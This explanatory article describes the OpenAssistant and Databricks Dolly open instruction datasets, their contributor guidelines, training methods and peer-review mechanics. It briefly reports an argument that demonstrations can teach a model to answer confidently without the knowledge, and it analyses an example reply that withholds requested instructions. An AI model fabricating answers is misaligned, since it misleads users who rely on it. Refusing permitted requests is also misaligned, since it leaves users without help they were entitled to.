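# Open instruction datasets written by volunteers and employees, and their published contributor guidelines

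## What are open instruction datasets, and why did volunteers and employees write them?

An instruction dataset is a collection of requests paired with good responses. Developers use it to train a language model, a program that predicts the next piece of a text, to act as an assistant. An open instruction dataset is one that anyone may download, read and reuse. Two came out within three days of each other in April 2023, both consisting mostly of text that people had written for the purpose. One came from OpenAssistant, a project with more than 13,500 volunteers, and the other from the software company Databricks, whose employees did the writing. Both projects also published their contributor guidelines, the instructions for people who write, label or rank the data.

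### From text predictor to assistant

After its first round of training, a language model only continues text. Given a request, it produces whatever its training makes likely to follow, which may be more requests, a forum post or fiction. *Hello Dolly* (Conover, Hayes and colleagues, 2023), the launch post for Databricks' first assistant model, includes outputs from one such model before and after further training. Given a request for five science fiction books to read next, the original model produced a rambling first-person passage about procrastination. After 30 minutes of training on about 50,000 requests and responses, it produced a numbered list of five titles, with *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* on it twice. The extra training had supplied the form of an answer and little else, and the post highlights the improvement in following instructions, not the quality of the text.

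The name for this further training is supervised fine-tuning, and its raw material is the demonstration: one human-written response that the model learns to imitate. In one record of the dataset that Databricks later released, the request is to say whom the rugby player Kyle Van Zyl was playing against when he scored 36 of his team's 61 points. A passage about his career comes with the request, and the response names Boland U21. During training the developer adjusts the model so that each successive word of the human response becomes more probable. If $x$ is the request and $y_1,\dots,y_T$ are the tokens (words or parts of words) of the response, training lowers the sum

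$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the token that the person actually wrote. A token at probability 0.1 adds 2.3 to the sum, and at 0.5 it adds only 0.7. Nothing in the formula measures whether the response is true or polite, or whether it obeys anybody's rules.

*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023), the project's research paper, describes two further stages that follow the method used for InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model that learned from the work of paid contractors. These stages start from a preference ranking, in which a person orders several responses to the same request from best to worst. Each OpenAssistant conversation has a prompter, who makes requests, and an assistant, who answers them, and volunteers usually play both roles. A message can have several competing replies,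 so the project stores an opening prompt and all the branches that follow it as a conversation tree. The description page of the project's last release, OpenAssistant's *Open Assistant Conversations Dataset Release 2 (OASST2)*, shows a tree that opens with "Why can't we divide by 0?" and has two assistant replies. Volunteers with a ranking task read such replies side by side and put the better one first. The published files record each reply's rank, with 0 for the top.

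From many such orderings a developer trains a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score $r$. The usual method splits each ranking into pairs, so that three ranked replies make three pairs, and for each pair lowers

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{better}}) - r(x, y_{\text{worse}})\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores cost 0.69, while a lead of two points for the preferred reply costs 0.13. In the last stage the assistant model writes responses of its own, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAssistant departed from the recipe in one respect. InstructGPT's rankers compared responses that a model had generated, whereas OpenAssistant's volunteers mostly ranked replies that other volunteers had written, because the project was already collecting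 those rankings for quality control.

OpenAssistant also collected labels, a simpler kind of record in which volunteers rate a single message. The sample message on the OASST2 page is the opening of a story set in 2035, written by a model. Three reviewers gave it an average of 0.416 for quality and 0.33 for creativity on a scale from 0 to 1, and none marked it as spam.

### Why the guidelines matter if the model never reads them

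The model is never trained on the contributor guidelines themselves. A project's policy, meaning what it has written down about how it wants the assistant to behave, reaches the model only through the responses people write and how they rank them. If a rule asks writers to admit uncertainty and half of them forget, the sum above gives their responses the same weight as those that follow the rule. Good guidelines therefore have little effect on the model without adherence, the degree to which a contribution does what the guidelines ask. Rankings can partly correct for this, since a volunteer who knows the rule can rank the offending reply last and the reward model will learn from that ranking. The Dolly records have no rankings, only a request, a response, a category and sometimes a reference passage, so the responses had to demonstrate whatever Databricks wanted from its assistant.

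A model also learns habits from its training data that no rule mentions. Stanford researchers built Alpaca in March 2023 by training a model on outputs from OpenAI's text-davinci-003. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) noted that its answers were typically shorter than ChatGPT's and attributed this to the short outputs in the training data.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argues that a correct demonstration may teach a model to make things up, according to The Decoder's *How ChatGPT data poisons open-source models*. If a demonstration correctly names the Han Solo spin-off film, a model that already has this fact learns to give correct answers, but a model without it may learn to answer whether or not it has the knowledge. The Decoder directs the argument at training data generated by ChatGPT. It seems to apply equally to answers that volunteers carefully look up,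 and Kilcher and colleagues say that writing an assistant reply often required outside research. If Schulman is right, a contributor could follow every rule and still teach the model to make things up, which the rules forbid.

### The position in early 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 but did not release the large sets of human-written examples behind its assistants. Yannic Kilcher, the machine-learning YouTuber who became OpenAssistant's public face, recalled in an interview on the Super Data Science Podcast (*OpenAssistant*, 2023) that the project grew out of a wish to replicate ChatGPT. He and his collaborators inferred from the InstructGPT paper that OpenAI must have collected data from people, and such data was the main thing open developers lacked.

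Open developers could instead have an existing assistant write the data cheaply. Taori and colleagues started from 175 human-written examples and prompted OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to produce more in the same style, which gave them 52,000 for less than $500. They then fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA model on these for under another $100 and called the result Alpaca. In a blind comparison by the five student authors, Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89. The team acknowledged that the test was small and limited to single exchanges, but it suggested that nobody needed to pay people to write the data.

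Taori and colleagues barred commercial use of Alpaca for three reasons: LLaMA's licence was non-commercial, OpenAI's terms of use prohibited developing competing models from its outputs, and they had not built adequate safety measures. New human-written data could remove only the second. Databricks' first Dolly model, released in March 2023, shows that OpenAI's terms were an obstacle even without LLaMA's licence. The model was built on an open model from the research group EleutherAI, so LLaMA's licence did not apply, but it was trained on Alpaca's data. In *Hello Dolly*, a blog note of 24 March, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) regretted the "license-encumbered" samples and guessed that somebody would soon produce a free replacement.

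Databricks did so in under three weeks. Its chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, told SiliconANGLE (2023) that the most common question about the first Dolly had been whether people could use it commercially, and that "the answer was unfortunately 'no'". He told VentureBeat (*Databricks releases Dolly 2.0, the first open, instruction-following LLM for commercial use*) that many supposedly open models were under "industrial capture" by such terms. Several news reports, including the Reuters story in ThePrint, say that ChatGPT generated the data, but the Alpaca team names text-davinci-003, a different OpenAI model. Databricks treated the restriction as real and wrote new data instead of testing the legal question of how far OpenAI's terms bind someone who only downloads another team's dataset.

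Both projects collected fresh human text for the sake of openness and licensing, but they gave the two reasons different weight. OpenAssistant mainly wanted openness. Kilcher and colleagues complain of a "monopolization of access to quality data" by a few laboratories, which left outsiders unable to study how to align a model with what people want from it. Databricks cared most about the licence, because its customers wanted to build products. Ghodsi also acknowledged a business interest, telling Reuters he hoped other companies would use the free data to make their own AI systems, possibly with Databricks' tools.

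A third argument concerned quality. Kilcher and colleagues hold that machine-generated instruction data falls short in complexity and creativity because it comes from a fixed list of instruction types. The Decoder also raises the concern that open models would inherit OpenAI's errors and biases. The claim about complexity and creativity is plausible, but Kilcher and colleagues assert it in their introduction without measuring it, and the licensing argument does not depend on it.

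### OpenAssistant

OpenAssistant was a project of LAION, an association for open-source AI whose image datasets had helped make the picture generator Stable Diffusion possible. Hahn's *OpenAssistant*, a report for the German technology site heise, names the developer Andreas Köpf and Kilcher as its driving forces. Köpf is also the first author, with Kilcher among the co-authors, of the conference version of the project's paper, *OpenAssistant Conversations*. LAION described the goal as an assistant that could run on a single high-end consumer graphics card. The oldest message in the data dates from 16 January 2023, and the first release followed on 15 April. It holds 461,292 quality ratings and 161,443 messages in 35 languages, of which English and Spanish are by far the most common. Kilcher (2023), in *OpenAssistant RELEASED! The world's best open-source Chat AI!*, advertised the messages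 and ratings together as "over 600k human-generated data points", although 8,576 of the messages are synthetic.

Only part of the OpenAssistant dataset is suited to training. Of its 66,497 conversation trees, 52,159 contain only an opening prompt that nobody had yet answered, and the 10,968 complete trees contain 92,365 messages. The licence is permissive and allows commercial use. *Open Assistant release* (Stanley, 2023), a developer's post from the day of publication, calls it a Creative Commons licence, while the project's page for the later OASST2 release gives Apache 2.0, a common software licence. Although the data licence was permissive, the models that OpenAssistant trained on top of LLaMA remained restricted to research because Meta's terms still applied to them, according to the same post.

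The volunteers were unpaid. Redmond AI donated the computing for training the models, and Stability AI and Hugging Face donated the computing for running them. The best evidence of why people gave their time is a survey that the project announced on its Discord chat server and that 270 people answered. Their stated motives varied widely. About 40% were contributing to an open-source project for the first time, and over 95% were glad they had taken part. Kilcher and colleagues point out that this method favours active members, so the satisfaction figure is probably weak evidence about people who wrote only a couple of prompts.

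### Databricks and Dolly

Databricks sells software for working with data and building AI systems. Its employees wrote the databricks-dolly-15k dataset during March and April 2023, according to the company's model description, *dolly-v2-12b*. Databricks released the dataset on 12 April together with Dolly 2.0, a 12-billion-parameter model it had trained on the new records alone. The dataset has just over 15,000 records, all in English, in eight categories such as brainstorming, summarization and open question answering. Seven of the categories come from the InstructGPT paper. The dataset's licence, Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike 3.0, permits commercial use provided adapted versions carry the same terms. The Wikipedia passages included in some records have the same licence.

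The number of Databricks employees who took part is less certain than the press coverage suggests. Willison (2023), in *Free Dolly*, wrote that the company recruited 5,000 of them, but SiliconANGLE gives 5,000 as the size of the workforce invited to a contest, and Databricks itself says only "thousands" in its description of the dataset. The contest was the incentive. Ghodsi told Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023) that management had set up a "gamified" process that rewarded staff for submitting examples and improving their colleagues' examples. Employees therefore wrote partly for their employer's reasons, unlike OpenAssistant's contributors.

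OpenAssistant had been collecting data since January, but Databricks published sooner and called its dataset the first open, human-generated instruction corpus of its kind. Three days later, Hahn reports, OpenAssistant's publishers presented their model as the first fully open-source one of this type trained on human data.

### How OpenAssistant ended

Databricks wrote Dolly in one short effort and had no volunteer community to maintain afterwards. OpenAssistant had a website, servers and moderators to manage, and on 24 October 2023 Kilcher announced in a video that the project was shutting down. According to Willison (2023), in *OpenAssistant is Completed*, the organisers considered the dataset a success because other teams were already training on it, but they could no longer justify the work of running the infrastructure and the moderation teams.

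Some supporters took this badly. In a thread on the code-hosting site GitHub titled *The Biggest Problem with Open Assistant Right Now*, JuliaBonita blamed a lack of leadership and poor communication. A member of the team replied that the core problem was that all the founders had other obligations, such as jobs and companies, and too few qualified volunteers wanted to contribute or take over the management. The two accounts are compatible, and the reply suggests that too few of the 13,500 contributors were able and willing to run the project.

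Contributions also fell off long before the announcement. LAION lists OASST2 as the final published dataset, and its repository, OpenAssistant's *oasst2* (2023), dates from 24 December. The dataset covers everything that volunteers submitted up to 5 November 2023, a total of 208,584 messages, of which 135,174 belong to 13,854 finished trees. Collection yielded nearly 11,000 finished trees in the first three months and roughly 2,900 more in the following seven.

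## What did OpenAssistant's guidelines tell volunteers to do?

OpenAssistant's volunteers worked from a single page of rules, LAION's *Guidelines*. It has separate lists of dos and don'ts for writing assistant replies, writing prompts, classifying messages and ranking replies, and ends with definitions of the labels. Writing assistant replies had the most rules, with 26, compared with 15 for writing prompts. Each task also had its own short introduction, and another page gave sample conversations.

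### How the text developed

The project began with much less guidance. LAION's *OpenAssistant Data Collection MVP*, a set of slides from 4 January 2023, describes the data the project wanted as conversations in which the assistant fulfils a task. The slides contain no safety rules for writers, and they instruct rankers to order replies "by quality" without defining quality. In one sample conversation, a prompter who is learning chess asks how to cheat, and the reply begins "I am a large…", which a footnote marks as a joke. The joke is presumably about ChatGPT's habit of introducing itself as a large language model before declining, though the project later asked its own volunteers to write a similar sentence.

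Collection was due to open eleven days after the slides. LAION lists getting a first version out fast "while we still have momentum" as one of the project's principles, which may explain why the early brief was so thin. Between that brief and the revised paper by Kilcher and colleagues, LAION invited volunteers to rate each guideline in a survey and to propose changes on GitHub. The revised paper reprints the full guidelines, which match the page on the website apart from formatting. Neither copy dates the individual rules. This complicates measuring adherence, because a reply written in January without a medical warning may not have broken any rule that existed at the time.

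### Writing as the assistant

LAION's *Providing an assistant reply*, the introduction to this task, told volunteers that they would "play the role of the chatbot". Many of the rules concern what the chatbot may claim. Writers had to present only information that credible sources support, unless the user requested otherwise, so a user could ask for a ghost story or the latest rumour. They also had to tell the user when something was unverified. LAION told them not to offer unfounded assumptions, and not to hide facts to lead the user to a particular conclusion.

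The guidelines had two extra rules for high-risk topics such as medicine, law and chemistry. When a user wanted advice on one of these topics, the writer had to explain the potential dangers. When a user asked any question about one, the writer had to add a disclaimer that the assistant is a language model that can get things wrong and that nobody should act on its reply without a professional's opinion. Read literally, the disclaimer rule covers even questions that don't ask for advice, such as "What does the pancreas do?"

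If a user asked for the assistant's opinion, volunteers had to give at least two common viewpoints without presenting any as the assistant's own. If the user insisted, they had to explain that by default the assistant has no personal opinions and can only emulate other people's. The rule applied to what LAION calls the default persona, so a prompter who asked for a pirate's view of the Royal Navy could still get one. The guidelines made no exception for questions on which one common viewpoint is false. If a user asked for the assistant's opinion on whether the Moon landings happened, it seems the volunteer had to include the hoax theory and would have needed the separate rule about verified information to justify adding that it is wrong.

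Writers could not avoid answering a question unless it violated a guideline. If a request was ambiguous and the reply might be wrong under another interpretation, they had to ask what the user meant. Replies had to be concise, free of unexplained jargon and typos, and polite even to rude users. In a sample conversation on LAION's *Examples* page, a user sends a string of random characters and then an insult. The assistant responds to the insult by apologising in case "my previous self" caused the upset and asking whether the user would like to talk about something specific.

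LAION also barred writers from supplying text that broke the law of Germany, the UK, the US or their own country of residence. They could not encourage violence, paedophilia or the violation of other people's rights, reveal non-public personal information about third parties, or give information useful for self-harm to a user who plausibly intended it. Nor could they paste text from elsewhere, including ChatGPT, "without editing". Taken literally, this permits edited ChatGPT text, but LAION's introduction for reviewers, *Classifying an assistant reply*, prohibits chatbot-generated replies altogether.

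### Writing as the prompter

LAION's *Providing an initial prompt or user reply* told prompters to imitate a person with a clear request of the kind that comes up in daily use. According to the guidelines, good prompts include questions people might otherwise ask a search engine or a specialist, and a mix of straightforward questions and ones without a clear answer. Prompters had to vary their phrasing, their politeness and the amount of context they gave, and could not resubmit a near copy of one of their earlier prompts.

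LAION's guidelines limited how realistic prompts could be. They banned typos and grammatical errors from prompts as well as replies, though real users make plenty of both, and required prompters to signal a change of subject. Kilcher and colleagues describe a looser task, in which prompter replies faced no strict quality requirements and could take the conversation in an entirely new direction. Volunteers who followed the guidelines exactly would have written tidier conversations than the paper's description suggests.

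Two more prohibitions affect what the data can teach about safety. Under the guidelines, prompters could not attempt jailbreaks, which are requests designed to override the assistant's purpose. They also could not write requests that the assistant would have to refuse in order to avoid producing harmful content.

### Labels and rankings

The January slides did not define "quality", but the guidelines told reviewers to score it by how well a message followed the guidelines, with factual accuracy and helpfulness "first and foremost". In principle, the released quality scores are therefore volunteers' estimates of adherence to the guidelines. These estimates are coarse because no label exists for any particular rule about warnings or opinions. A missing medical warning, a one-sided answer to a request for an opinion, a factual mistake and poor spelling all lower the same score.

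The table paraphrases the definitions that LAION gave reviewers. The last five rows are scales with five points, and the rest are yes-or-no questions.

| Label | What the reviewer had to decide |
|---|---|
| Spam | Is the text unrelated to the conversation, or an unlikely way to open one? |
| Bad reply | Does the reply miss the request, ignore relevant parts of it or contain errors? |
| Not target language | Is it in the wrong language, without a request for that? |
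| Not appropriate | Does a prompt lack a clear request? |
| Contains PII (personally identifying information) | Could non-public details identify the user or a private third party? |
| Hate speech | Is there prejudice against a group that German, UK, US or local law protects? |
| Sexual content | Does it contain or request sexually explicit material? |
| Quality | How well does it follow the guidelines? |
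| Humour | Is there sarcasm, wordplay or similar? |
| Creativity | Is the prompt unusual and challenging, or the reply's approach unique? |
| Politeness | Is it courteous to the other side, or dismissive and insulting? |
| Violence | Does it describe violent acts explicitly, or glorify or play down violence? |

The guidelines define "not appropriate" as a label for prompts with no clear request, but a reviewer who did not look up the definition would probably use it for offensive text. The project's own researchers seem to have understood it that way too. When Kilcher and colleagues compared human labels with the scores of an automatic toxicity detector, they counted "not appropriate" as a toxicity label, alongside hate speech and sexual content. In the released data, the label may therefore not mean what the guidelines say.

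The guidelines also told reviewers to research whether a reply was accurate, and to skip it if they could not find out. Reviewers had to set aside their personal beliefs, so they were not supposed to give a reply a low score for including an opinion the user had asked for.

LAION's *Ranking assistant replies* told rankers to check first that a reply fulfilled the request without factual errors, and only then to apply the other guidelines. Under those, rankers were to penalise missing warnings, hard-to-read text, and padding that buried the information, but not length itself. They were to rank a reply that admitted to not knowing the answer below a correct reply and above an incorrect one.

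The rule on admitting ignorance is relevant to Schulman's worry that demonstrations teach a model to answer whether or not it has the knowledge. A reward model trained on rankings that follow the rule would learn to score "I don't know" above a wrong answer. But volunteers can rank "I don't know" only if someone has written it, and the rules for writers don't mention that option. Those rules required writers to verify facts and not evade the question, so a volunteer who didn't know the answer probably looked it up or left the task to someone else.

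### Informed consent

Kilcher and colleagues say that the approach to risky requests draws on informed consent, the medical principle that patients decide for themselves once they understand the risks. The assistant should point out dangers and explain its own weaknesses, such as its tendency to make things up, instead of refusing whole categories of request. It should discourage or deny requests for illegal or highly inappropriate content. Neither the guidelines nor the examples page uses the term "informed consent". Volunteers had the individual rules and a handful of sample conversations, and had to work out the principle themselves for cases these didn't cover.

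In one of LAION's examples, a user has heard that fractal wood burning, which uses electricity to burn branching patterns into wood, is a fun project and wants help setting it up. The model answer explains that the method often uses a microwave transformer, that the voltage is high enough to drive a current through the body, and that one slip could be fatal. It then recommends looking into safer ways to make such patterns, such as using static electricity from rubbing fur or carpet.

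This reply informs the user without forbidding anything, but it omits the setup instructions the user asked for. The request breaks none of the rules for prompts, so a strict reader could say the reply evades it. Under the order of priority for rankers, a reply that gave the same warning and then accurate instructions should rank higher because it fulfils the request. But the example suggests that the project would have preferred the reply without instructions, at least when a mistake could be fatal.

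A second example is closer to informed consent in the medical sense, because the user hears the risk and an alternative before deciding. An Ethiopian user with a broken leg asks how to make a cast. In the model answer, the assistant urges the user to see a doctor, mentions that Doctors Without Borders provides free care in Ethiopia, and offers to help with the cast if the user still wants to make one "despite the health risk".

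The examples page also shows how the same question can need different answers. A user who asks, with no preamble, which European countries offer assisted suicide gets a list. In a separate conversation the user has first asked what to do about feeling worthless, and the question about assisted suicide then gets no list. The reply expresses concern and offers the number of a suicide prevention line if the user names a country. (Asking for the country is allowed, since the rules on personal information permit questions that are relevant and cannot identify anyone.)

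These model answers fall short of the rules they illustrate. The list of countries omits Spain, whose euthanasia law took effect in 2021, and the advice on worthlessness uses "exasperate" instead of "exacerbate". The list also has no disclaimer, although the question is about both medicine and law. If the guidelines' own examples don't follow the disclaimer rule literally, volunteers could hardly know when to do so.

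### Humans writing as a language model

When given a medical question, a conscientious volunteer playing the chatbot would look up the answer, check it against a good source, and then add that, as a language model, they might be wrong. The volunteer is not a language model, but the disclaimer makes sense as training data because it is true of the model that will learn from it.

Deciding what the assistant could know was harder. LAION barred information the assistant could not access, and its only example was the current weather. Last week's election result is a less obvious case, because a volunteer could verify it in seconds but a model without web access could not have it. LAION also hoped that the finished assistant would be able to retrieve information from the internet, so the project's plans did not settle what counted as inaccessible.

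The required disclaimer could also cause volunteers' own replies to be removed as ChatGPT output. Kilcher and colleagues searched for and deleted messages containing phrases such as "as a large language model". The guidelines used "as a language model", which an exact search for the longer phrase would miss, but a volunteer who added the word "large" could have a genuine reply deleted.

### Few chances to refuse

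Flat refusals of plainly harmful requests, and demonstrations of an assistant resisting a jailbreak, could enter the data only if prompters broke the rules. Prompters who followed the rules could still elicit a refusal if only part of a request was a problem, or if the earlier conversation changed the meaning of an innocent question, as in the assisted suicide example. Yet the approach Kilcher and colleagues describe includes denying requests for illegal content, and they say that prompts should explore "a diverse and challenging set of inputs".

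The examples page has the same problem. The random characters and the insult are prompts without a clear request, which prompters were not allowed to write, and the suicidal user's last question comes close to one that the assistant can only refuse. LAION gives no reason for the prohibition, but a plausible one is that thousands of strangers invited to write harmful requests would have filled a public dataset with them and given the moderators far more work. The prohibition seems reasonable for a volunteer project, but it meant that refusal had the least planned coverage of any behaviour in the data.

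### Legal judgement from lay writers

OpenAssistant's guidelines required text to be lawful in Germany, the UK, the US and the writer's own country, so in practice the strictest of these legal systems applied. Holocaust denial, for example, is a crime in Germany but protected speech in the US, so an American volunteer would have to know some German law to see that it was prohibited. Because the writer's own country was included, the same sentence could be acceptable from one volunteer and a violation from another. The hate speech label also depended on the country, so two reviewers in different countries could apply its definition correctly to the same message and give different answers. The guidelines also required the assistant to warn users not to act on legal information without a professional's opinion.

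The legality rule probably came from LAION's *Terms of Service*. In a copy on a version of the site hosted by the Colombian bank Bancolombia, users promise not to generate text that violates the law of the same four places. The clause also prohibits content that glorifies violence, paedophilic content and content that violates other people's personal rights, which closely matches the guidelines' list. In it, LAION, which is based in Hamburg, reserves the right to file a criminal complaint. If so, the rule served mainly to protect LAION, which would explain why it gives a writer little help with a borderline reply.

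The terms prohibit pornographic content, but the guidelines' lists for writers don't mention sexual content involving adults. The guidelines include it only as a label for reviewers to apply. A volunteer who read only the guidelines could reasonably have concluded that explicit stories were allowed.

### One medical question under the rules

Suppose a prompter writes, "I took ibuprofen two hours ago and my head still hurts. Can I take paracetamol as well?" This prompt follows OpenAssistant's guidelines because it makes a clear request and reflects an everyday need.

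A volunteer could follow the guidelines by writing: "Most healthy adults can take paracetamol after ibuprofen, because the two drugs work differently. Keep to the dose on each packet, and check that you aren't also taking a cold remedy that contains paracetamol, since too much can damage your liver. I'm a language model and can make mistakes, so please check with a pharmacist or doctor before you take it." This reply answers the question, names a danger, and ends with the disclaimer. The volunteer would also need to have checked the facts, but nobody can tell from the text whether they did.

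The reply "Yes, they work differently, so go ahead" breaks the rules because it mentions no danger and has no disclaimer, even though it is friendly, concise and true for most adults. A volunteer who wrote only "I can't give medical advice" would break the rule against dodging.

Careful readers could disagree about whether this reply follows the rule: "Most healthy adults can, within the limits on each packet. Too much paracetamol can damage your liver, so ask a pharmacist first if you have liver problems or take other medicines." A strict reader would fault it because it doesn't mention that the assistant is a language model and it sends only some users to a professional, a distinction the rule doesn't make. A more lenient reader could point out that the answer in the broken leg example doesn't mention being a language model either.

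The disagreement would also affect the rankings. Both replies with a warning are accurate and fulfil the request, so their order depends on the less important rules. The strict reader would rank the reply with the full disclaimer first, while the lenient reader might prefer the shorter one because a third of the longer reply is boilerplate. The two readers would agree only on ranking "go ahead" below both.

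## How did the rules reach OpenAssistant's volunteers, and how were they enforced?

OpenAssistant apparently had no way to make sure that its volunteers knew the rules. The first general rule on LAION's guidelines page was to read and understand the guidelines for a task before doing it. But neither that page nor the paper by Kilcher and colleagues describes a quiz, a trial task or any check that a volunteer had opened the guidelines. As far as these documents show, a newcomer could sign up and start writing as the assistant straight away.

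### Where volunteers met the rules

Volunteers did most of the work on the project's website. They chose a type of task or let the software pick one at random, with more weight on tasks in short supply. Someone writing as the assistant saw the conversation so far and a text box. A reviewer saw one highlighted message with a fixed list of questions. A ranker dragged replies into order and could mark all of them as factually incorrect.

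The rules themselves were on other pages. In its introduction for reviewers, for example, LAION told anyone unsure about a label to follow a link to its definition. A reviewer who mistakenly assumed that "not appropriate" meant offensive would have had no reason to click. The screens also changed during the project, and Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge that early users had a less refined version.

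Volunteers could also contribute through Discord. LAION's *Introduction to Open Assistant for developers* lists two Discord bots for gathering data, and LAION's January slides describe a plan for a bot to hand out tasks by direct message. The guidelines also directed volunteers to Discord if they couldn't tell whether a message broke a rule.

Volunteers who disliked a rule and knew how to use GitHub could propose a change there, such as a narrower medical disclaimer. According to LAION's guide for contributors, edits to the documentation were welcome at any time, but at least one reviewer responsible for that part of the project had to approve each change. The guide explains how to translate the website's text but doesn't mention translating the guidelines, so some of the many Spanish-speaking volunteers may have worked on a Spanish website with English rules.

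The guidelines asked for concise replies, but the writing screen had a progress bar under the text box meant to encourage longer ones, according to Kilcher and colleagues. They don't give the length at which the bar filled up. If two or three sentences were enough, the bar would only have discouraged one-line answers, which would fit the guidelines' request for relevant further details. But volunteers saw the bar every time they wrote a reply and had to open another page to see the rule, so the bar probably had more influence where the two conflicted.

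### What the contributor survey can show

The best published evidence on whether volunteers understood their task is the project's Discord survey, a Google Form on demographics, motivation and satisfaction. It had 270 respondents, about 2% of all contributors. Kilcher and colleagues report that 218 respondents (81%) agreed or strongly agreed that the website made it clear what to do and how to contribute, while 31 were neutral and 21 disagreed.

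The statement was about the website, so a volunteer who had never opened the guidelines could honestly agree with it. The survey was also biased towards active members, and someone who gave up in confusion after one task probably never saw it. The result is decent evidence that active contributors could navigate the site, but little evidence of whether they knew the rules.

Respondents were less positive about getting help. Only 59% agreed that they could always ask the community and the moderators, although the project had recruited all the respondents on Discord, where it told people to ask questions. LAION ran a separate survey on the individual guidelines, which would be more useful here, but Kilcher and colleagues don't report the answers.

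### From prompt to finished tree

LAION's technical documentation lists ten states that a conversation tree can be in, including "growing", "ranking" and "ready for export". Kilcher and colleagues published the settings that governed these steps at the time of writing, but the project had changed them along the way. At least one, the limit on waiting prompts, cannot have applied throughout. The software was to stop requesting prompts in a language once more than 1,000 were waiting in the lottery, which allows roughly 35,000 across 35 languages, but the first release has 52,159 waiting prompts.

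OpenAssistant used a lottery because writing prompts was far more popular than answering them. A prompt had to pass peer review and then be chosen in a random draw before anyone could reply to it. Prompts still waiting make up 78% of the trees in the first release, so even most carefully written prompts had probably received no reply by then.

Under the published settings, a message could have at most two replies, each assistant reply received one follow-up from a prompter, and the target size for a conversation tree was nine messages. A tree could reach that size with an opening prompt, two assistant replies, a follow-up to each, and two assistant replies to each follow-up. Each message needed three reviews, and each of the three pairs of competing assistant replies needed three rankings. Even if nothing went wrong, a tree like this took 45 tasks, made up of nine messages to write, 27 reviews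 and nine rankings.

The project gave out these tasks one at a time so that a volunteer could leave at any point without wasting other people's work. As a result, several strangers usually wrote the assistant's side of a single conversation. This made it harder to follow the guidelines' instruction to keep the assistant's style and tone consistent, since no volunteer could do so alone.

### What peer review could block

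The software accepted a message if its review score was at least 0.6. Kilcher and colleagues don't give the formula for this score, although the formula determines whether peer review enforced the guidelines or only kept out junk. They do describe what happened after reviewers applied each kind of label.

| What reviewers recorded | What happened next |
|---|---|
| Spam, according to several reviewers | The software removed the message |
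| Wrong language, personal information, hate speech, sexual content or "not appropriate" | A human moderator reviewed the message |
| Ratings for quality, creativity, humour, politeness and harmlessness | The project stored them for later analysis |

A message could fail review without any reviewer marking it as spam. One example, in a translated copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, is an assistant reply that recommends two websites for downloading game modifications. All three reviewers marked it as being in the wrong language, and its average quality rating was 0.25. The reply stayed in the data but was marked as having failed review. The language label is a more likely reason than the low rating, because the project only stored quality ratings for later use.

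Reviewers also seem to have had a few compulsory questions. In another copy on Hugging Face, three people answered the questions about spam, language and quality for a reply about monopsony, but only two answered the others. Feedback titled "Spam shouldn't be required to click every time" in LAION's *Open-Assistant Discussions* suggests that at least the spam question was compulsory.

The most likely reading is that only spam and wrong-language labels counted towards acceptance. If so, peer review filtered out junk but did not enforce most of the guidelines. LAION had defined the quality label as adherence to the guidelines, but a low quality rating would not have blocked a message. Even if three reviewers all gave "Yes, they work differently, so go ahead" the lowest rating because it lacked a warning and a disclaimer, the software would still accept it.

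Even for the faults that counted, one objection was probably not enough. Suppose the score is the share of reviewers who do not object. One objection out of three leaves a score of 0.67, which passes, and two bring it down to 0.33. If each reviewer independently spots a fault with probability $p$, the chance that at least two of them do is

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3.$$

For a fault that each reviewer spots 70% of the time, this gives 78.4%, so three reviewers do better than one. For a subtler fault that each spots 30% of the time, it gives 21.6%, which is worse than the 30% from a single reviewer with a veto. But requiring two objections protects good messages. If each reviewer wrongly objects to one good message in ten, at least two of the three will object to a given good message only 2.8% of the time.

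The reviewers' mistakes were probably less independent than assumed. Reviewers who learned the job from the same screens would tend to miss the same things, so the second and third would add little.

Follow-up messages from prompters received the lightest checks. Under the published settings, the software showed reviewers the full list of questions for every opening prompt and assistant reply, but only one time in ten for a prompter's reply. If it sampled separately for each of the three reviewers, no reviewer saw the questions about personal information or hate speech for 73% of these messages. This seems a poor place to save effort, since users would naturally add details about their own situation in a follow-up. Volunteers could also label any message on their own initiative, which would have caught some of the problems that these reviews missed.

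### Automatic removal

The software applied two further rules without a moderator's decision. It deleted any reply that received more than four red flags from users, or abandoned the whole tree if the flags were on the opening prompt. It also halted a tree if more than 25 people skipped the task of replying to one of its messages.

The rule about skipping could have penalized good prompts, because the guidelines asked prompters for questions that need specialist knowledge, and volunteers who couldn't verify an answer were right to skip such questions. But the limit of 25 skips was generous. In another copy of the data on Hugging Face, one message had six skipped replies and four skipped reviews and still had an average quality rating of 0.92.

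Deleting a message also deleted everything below it in the tree, as Kilcher and colleagues point out, so a careful answer could disappear because of a fault in the message above it.

The server also calculated toxicity scores, according to a copy of its setup instructions on OpenI, a Chinese code-hosting platform. None of the published moderation settings refers to these scores, so they probably didn't affect whether the software accepted a message.

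### Merging three rankings into one

For each set of competing replies, the project collected three rankings and merged them with a voting procedure called ranked pairs, or Tideman's method. The procedure counts how many rankers preferred each reply to each of the others. It then accepts these results one at a time, starting with the strongest, and skips any that would contradict those already accepted.

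In Kilcher and colleagues' example, two people rank three replies in the order A, B, C, and a third person ranks them B, A, C. All three people prefer A to C and B to C, so the method accepts these two results first. A beats B by only two votes to one, but this contradicts neither of the other results, so the method accepts it too. The final order is A, B, C.

Majority preferences can form a circle. If three people rank the replies A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No majority is weaker than the others, so there is no reason to drop one in particular, and the order depends on how the software breaks ties. With three rankers and three replies, every circle is tied in this way. But the published settings allow at most two replies per message, which makes circles impossible and reduces Tideman's method to a simple majority vote.

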